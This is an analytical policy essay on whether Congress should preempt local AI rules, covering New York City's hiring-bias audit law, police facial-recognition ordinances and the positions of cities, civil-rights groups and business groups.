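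The evidence on cost is just as thin. AI Audits USA, which sells audits, puts the starting price for a single tool at about $1,500 to $2,000, and more for complex projects. That is roughly the maximum fine for one or two days of unlawful use. The price excludes lawyers, staff time and the work of getting data from vendors, which the auditors described as the hard part. Software may make the calculations cheaper. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program their company built for the purpose. No independent study has added up what employers spend, so claims that the law is ruinous or that it costs almost nothing are both guesses.

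### How police got around facial recognition rules

The record on surveillance ordinances comes mainly from journalists who obtained police documents. San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition also covers results obtained by other agencies. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban began in 2019. The police department said none had produced a match. Five searches in about five years is very few for a large police force, so the ban has worked fairly well if the count is complete. The count may be incomplete because it depends on officers having recorded requests they were not supposed to make.

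New Orleans had a more serious breach of its rules. The city banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, allowing police to request searches of still images in violent-crime investigations if they reported them to the council. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live facial-recognition alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras run by the non-profit Project NOLA. The cameras scanned passers-by for people on a watch list. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, but the police had left the alerts out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, and council members then proposed legalising them.

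In both cities, the police got the technology from someone the ordinance did not cover. A city can close this loophole, as San Francisco tried to do, but it can enforce the rule only if someone outside the police department sees the requests.

Oakland's approval process has worked more openly, although it has not always restrained the police. In December 2025 the city council approved a roughly $2 million contract for licence-plate cameras without the city privacy commission's endorsement. The council was allowed to do this because the commission only advises. San Diego found a similar process burdensome. Its 2022 ordinance required the council to review technology that departments already used, and the council later postponed the deadline and narrowed the list of technologies covered.

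Official reviews in New York have found the same reliance on self-reporting that weakens Local Law 144. A 2020 city law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but the department's inspector general found in 2022 that many of the policies were too general to tell the public much. State auditors who reviewed the city's wider use of AI criticised it for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

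Most evidence on facial recognition and crime comes from cities that adopted the technology, not cities that banned it. A 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy these systems may differ in other ways, such as having better-funded police, so the result is at best suggestive of how San Francisco's ban affected violent crime. However, by January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide in which police relied on a false match.

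A city ban can do little beyond the city's borders, as one wrongful arrest shows. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The false match came from the sheriff's office in neighboring Jefferson Parish, where New Orleans's ordinance does not apply. There seems to be no study of whether bans reduce wrongful arrests overall, or of how much extra time police spend and how many cases go unsolved because of them.

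### Repeal, repair or a federal rule

Local Law 144 has produced a few dozen reports of doubtful quality and no known fines, which supporters of repeal can cite. But repeal would probably save employers little, because a company that decides the law does not cover it doesn't pay for an audit, and until now the city has hardly ever questioned such a decision. Both the burden and the possible benefit would grow if Levine began bringing cases.

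The council could address these faults by requiring employers to file their audits in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and by defining covered tools according to what the software does instead of how much weight a recruiter gives it. Vendors are harder to regulate because, as Wright and colleagues note, many are based outside the city's jurisdiction. Congress could impose duties on them that New York would struggle to enforce. This is an argument for a federal audit requirement, not for a federal law that removes the city's requirement without replacing it.

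The record doesn't show which of these is best, because no one has yet seen a government properly enforce a bias-audit law. If DCWP starts checking employers that have published nothing, it could at least find out how many of them were required to publish.

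## What local officials, civil-rights groups and industry argue

The national associations of cities and counties oppose any federal preemption of local AI rules, but they rarely mention rules like New York's Local Law 144 and argue mostly about local governments' own use of AI. Business groups mostly complain about state rules. Statements, letters and testimony show what an organisation wants and how it argues for it, but they are poor evidence of what city rules do or what would happen without them.

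### What cities and counties are defending

On June 26, 2025, five days before the Senate removed the moratorium, six associations, including the National Association of Counties, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the National League of Cities, wrote to congressional leaders. Their letter, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, urged Congress to drop the moratorium and "oppose any future attempts to preempt state and local governments" on AI. Taken literally, that would mean opposing even a narrow preemption clause about model development.

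The cities' group was slightly less absolute that November, when senators considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. National League of Cities' *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025) argues that local leaders must be able to decide how far their communities "embrace AI and the data centers that support them", particularly while there is no comprehensive federal framework. This wording leaves open whether the League would accept some preemption in exchange for a good federal law. In *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, Dowdall and Conover, writing for the counties' association, worry that counties would lose the power to regulate AI for residents and to set conditions when buying it. None of these documents mentions hiring audits.

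The cities and mayors then joined three state bodies in December 2025 to ask President Trump to reconsider his executive order. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), which the counties' association did not sign, proposes an intergovernmental working group in which state and local officials would help shape national policy.

New York City's leaders have put more effort into adding AI rules than into fighting preemption. In November 2025 the council passed a package called the GUARD Act. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), the package sets standards for testing city agencies' AI tools and creates an office to audit those tools and investigate public complaints. Because these rules govern the city's own use of AI, they would probably survive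 most of the federal proposals.

Some council members have also wanted to strengthen Local Law 144. A 2024 bill by Julie Menin, now the council's speaker, would have set up a working group to review enforcement and advise on "passing criteria" for hiring tools, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024). It had nine sponsors and lapsed at the end of the session. The bill addressed a weakness that a City of New York profile (2025) lists among the law's limitations, which is that employers need not act when an audit finds bias.

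Mayor Mamdani does not seem to have taken a public position on AI preemption, but his plans depend on local authority. Crowell & Moring expects lawsuits by the city to be central to his consumer agenda (*NYC's Mayor Mamdani Joins the Wave of Local Consumer Protection Enforcement*, 2026). New York City Public Advocate Jumaane Williams argued in September 2026 that the city should act early because its AI industry is growing fast.

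Many other opponents of preemption speak only of states. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) urges Congress not to stop states from enacting or enforcing AI laws. In June 2026, more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states sent a similar letter about the Great American AI Act. A bill that preempted only local laws could give both groups what they asked for and still end Local Law 144. New York's state legislators were more careful to include local laws. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium* (Gonzalez, 2025) objects to a moratorium on "state and local" legislation.

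### Civil-rights groups and a law they find too weak

Some groups that oppose preemption never liked Local Law 144. While the council was considering the bill, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, organised a letter against it. Wired reported in January 2021 that the NAACP and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had signed it. The project's founder feared that employers would cite a passed audit to defend themselves against discrimination claims. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the New York Times in 2023 that the city had watered down what could have been a landmark law.

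Both AI Now and Givens's group have nevertheless opposed federal preemption. AI Now's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* is one of the few documents from either side that mention local authority in the title. It argues that employers and landlords increasingly use AI at the expense of workers and tenants, and that federal officials are trying to stop the governments closest to the people affected from responding.

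These groups can consistently call the city law weak and oppose preemption, because a federal ban would stop the council from strengthening the law. But they can't easily argue that job applicants would lose much if Congress preempted the law as it now stands. Their better argument is about the stronger law that New York might pass later.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has the most direct stake in local rules. Since 2016 it has promoted a model ordinance that requires a city council's approval before police acquire surveillance technology, and it opposed the 2025 moratorium. Its researchers are among those who want New York to fix its hiring law.

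Alejandra Montoya-Boyer is vice president for technology at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of national groups. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, she objects that the Great American AI Act leaves civil rights out, and warns that people "across the nation" could lose jobs, housing or their liberty to faulty AI systems. A federal bill with strong civil-rights protections might answer her objection even if it displaced some local rules.

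The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that the executive branch cannot preempt state laws. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission lacked the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The commission's theory would apply poorly to Local Law 144 anyway, because an employer can comply without altering its software.

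### What business groups say about local rules

Supporters of preemption also talk mainly about states. In November 2025 Trump asked Congress for one federal standard to replace "50 State Regulatory Regimes". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the 2025 moratorium, which covered cities, but its arguments did not focus on them. Wright and Britt, the president and general counsel of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, asked Congress to extend the moratorium to many state privacy laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the White House's March 2026 recommendations.

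Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counts New York City's law as part of the problem. Its *Trump Calls for Federal Standard to Block State AI Laws* (2025) lists the city's audits beside state laws in Colorado, California and Illinois, and says companies struggle with different definitions of a hiring tool and conflicting rules on notice. The firm expected Congress to exempt rules on discrimination and applicant screening from any preemption, and told clients to prepare for bias testing regardless.

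BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Workday, objected to the audit requirement itself. It said independent audits were not yet feasible because auditors had no common standards or professional body, the New York Times reported in 2023. The interviews with auditors later that year gave this claim considerable support.

The most detailed criticism of Local Law 144 comes from the city's large employers. Their association, the Partnership for New York City, calls the law premature and "essentially impossible to implement" in its *Partnership Testimony on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Workforce* (2024). It argues that the council rushed the bill through without consulting employers, that nobody knows which tools the law covers or who is qualified to audit them, and that the law may not prevent any discrimination.

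Some of this is exaggerated. Employers had published dozens of audits by the following month, so compliance was possible. The council took about 21 months to pass the bill, and several of the auditors interviewed recalled large employers lobbying over its definitions. The complaint about confusion is much better founded, since researchers and auditors who want a stronger law also make it. The Partnership asked New York's state legislature to wait for federal guidance rather than copy the city's law. It did not ask Congress to preempt that law.

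Pollsters have asked voters about state regulation of AI but don't seem to have asked about city or county rules. YouGov surveys for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, found in 2025 that voters opposed, by about three to one, stopping states from regulating AI. Voters who want their state to regulate AI may not want every city in it to do so too.

### How much of a patchwork do cities create?

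Companies usually argue for preemption on the grounds that they can't follow different rules in every place. Local governments could make this problem far worse, since there are 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities according to the associations' own letter, but few have passed AI laws. There seems to be no national count of these laws, but New York still appears to be the only city that requires hiring audits, and roughly two dozen local governments have adopted surveillance ordinances like the ACLU's model. Even if a hundred local governments had AI laws, they would be fewer than one in two hundred.

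A company could reasonably answer that it has to plan for laws that cities may pass later, but past Congresses have usually waited. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reviews a century of new technologies and finds that differing laws were seldom enough to justify preemption. Congress tended to act once conflicting rules had begun to multiply in a truly national market. Carmakers asked for a national emissions standard only after New York and Pennsylvania had considered following California. Congress can also move fast when it has to. For example, it overrode Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food less than a month after the law took effect.

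Vermont was an outlier, and Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest preempting an outlier only if the state stands alone, its rule is flawed, and the rule is likely to become the national standard in practice. Local Law 144 meets the first condition and arguably the second. It fails the third, because other cities have not copied it in the five years since the council passed it, and employers can limit their compliance to New York jobs. But a developer can't train a separate model for each city, which is why Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal rules strongest for model development.

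Their history is almost entirely about states, but calorie counts are a good local precedent. New York City began requiring chain restaurants to post them on menus in 2008. Other cities, counties and states followed with their own rules, and the restaurant industry came to prefer a single standard. In 2010 Congress required calorie counts at chains with 20 or more outlets and, for those chains, preempted state and local rules that were not identical to the federal one. Congress thus replaced the city's rule with a very similar national one. But restaurants did not have to comply with the federal rule until 2018, which suggests that Congress should keep a local rule in force until its replacement is working.

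Hiring raises a narrower version of the patchwork problem, because a New York employer may recruit from anywhere and the law covers remote jobs tied to a city office. But cities also regulate employment in other ways that affect national companies. New York requires pay ranges in ads for jobs that people could do from the city, and in February 2026 it expanded time-off protections for more than five million New Yorkers (Maag, 2026). These rules are an imperfect comparison to the audit law, because an employer knows what it pays but may need a vendor's records to complete an audit.

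### What would replace the audit

New York's weak enforcement gives employers a better argument than the patchwork does. A law that the city barely enforces may impose costs on conscientious companies and do little about the rest. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite an economic theory that the most local government able to manage a subject should regulate it, provided its rules mainly affect its own area. New York's record up to mid-2025 casts doubt on whether the city could manage hiring audits, although its consumer department now has more money and staff.

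Preemption would help applicants only if a federal agency protected them from biased hiring tools instead, and federal agencies have been withdrawing from that work. When the Partnership for New York City urged patience in 2024, it pointed to guidance on AI and hiring discrimination from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. In September, the commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, whose lawyers won the 1971 Supreme Court case that established such claims, condemned Trump's order.

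Applicants can still sue, because Congress has not changed the statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software, proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. But applicants seldom know how often a tool rejects people like them, and Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require anyone to publish this information. The published figures are often poor, but they are more useful than they were in 2021 because federal enforcement is receding.

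Senator Ed Markey introduced a federal replacement, the AI Civil Rights Act, in 2024 and again in December 2025. It would require independent audits of algorithms used in hiring, housing and lending. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supports it, but neither chamber has passed it. The audits in the FRONTIER Act concern catastrophic risk, so a rejected applicant would learn nothing from them.

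### Who should control police surveillance

Local control is easiest to defend when a city regulates its own police. Residents pay for the department, elect the officials who oversee it and suffer from its mistakes.

One objection to local rules is that protection from a false arrest shouldn't depend on where someone lives. The ACLU has supported both local ordinances and a national rule. It endorsed another bill by Markey that would have halted federal use of facial recognition and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. A national rule conflicts with local control only if it forbids cities to be stricter. A federal minimum would protect people in places with no ordinance and leave San Francisco's ban in place. The current White House has shown no interest in such a minimum, so for now the practical alternative to local rules on police is usually state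 law or no rule at all.

### The compromises on offer

Congress could preempt city rules on business but keep the rules cities set for their own use of AI. The White House's recommendations, which the technology industry supports, come close to this, since they would let states govern their own use of AI. Such a law would protect much of the local control that the city and county associations emphasise, over what local governments buy, how they use it and where data centres go. So although the associations demand no preemption at all, they might fight it less hard than they fought the moratorium. Job applicants in New York and shoppers in Portland would lose the protection of their cities' rules on business.

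A federal floor would suit civil-rights groups better. On November 19, 2026, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act would stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Jacobs has taken a similar position on her own bill, and Hung recommends federal baselines with waivers for states that want to experiment. Deciding which law is more protective would be hard. If Congress banned hiring tools with very low impact ratios but required no publication, New York's law would be stricter on disclosure and weaker on results, and a judge would have to decide whether it counted as more protective. Sponsors would also need to say whether cities, as well as states, could exceed the floor.

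Another approach is to preempt local rules only where a federal duty covers the same matter. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act's clause does this by limiting preemption to the functions the act takes over, and names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. This fits the Carnegie history, in which Congress typically supplied a federal rule when it removed state ones. The approach also relies less on the line between development and deployment. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects that line to be hard to draw because developers keep updating models after release. If preemption had to match a federal duty, New York's audit requirement would be safe until Congress enacted its own.

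Congress could also protect state authority and let each state decide whether its cities may regulate AI. This would satisfy many state officials but give mayors very little, because state overrides of local AI rules, such as Texas's, would stand. The U.S. Conference of Mayors has joined state legislators in opposing federal preemption, but it has also condemned state legislatures for overriding city laws, in a resolution it passed in Columbus, Ohio.
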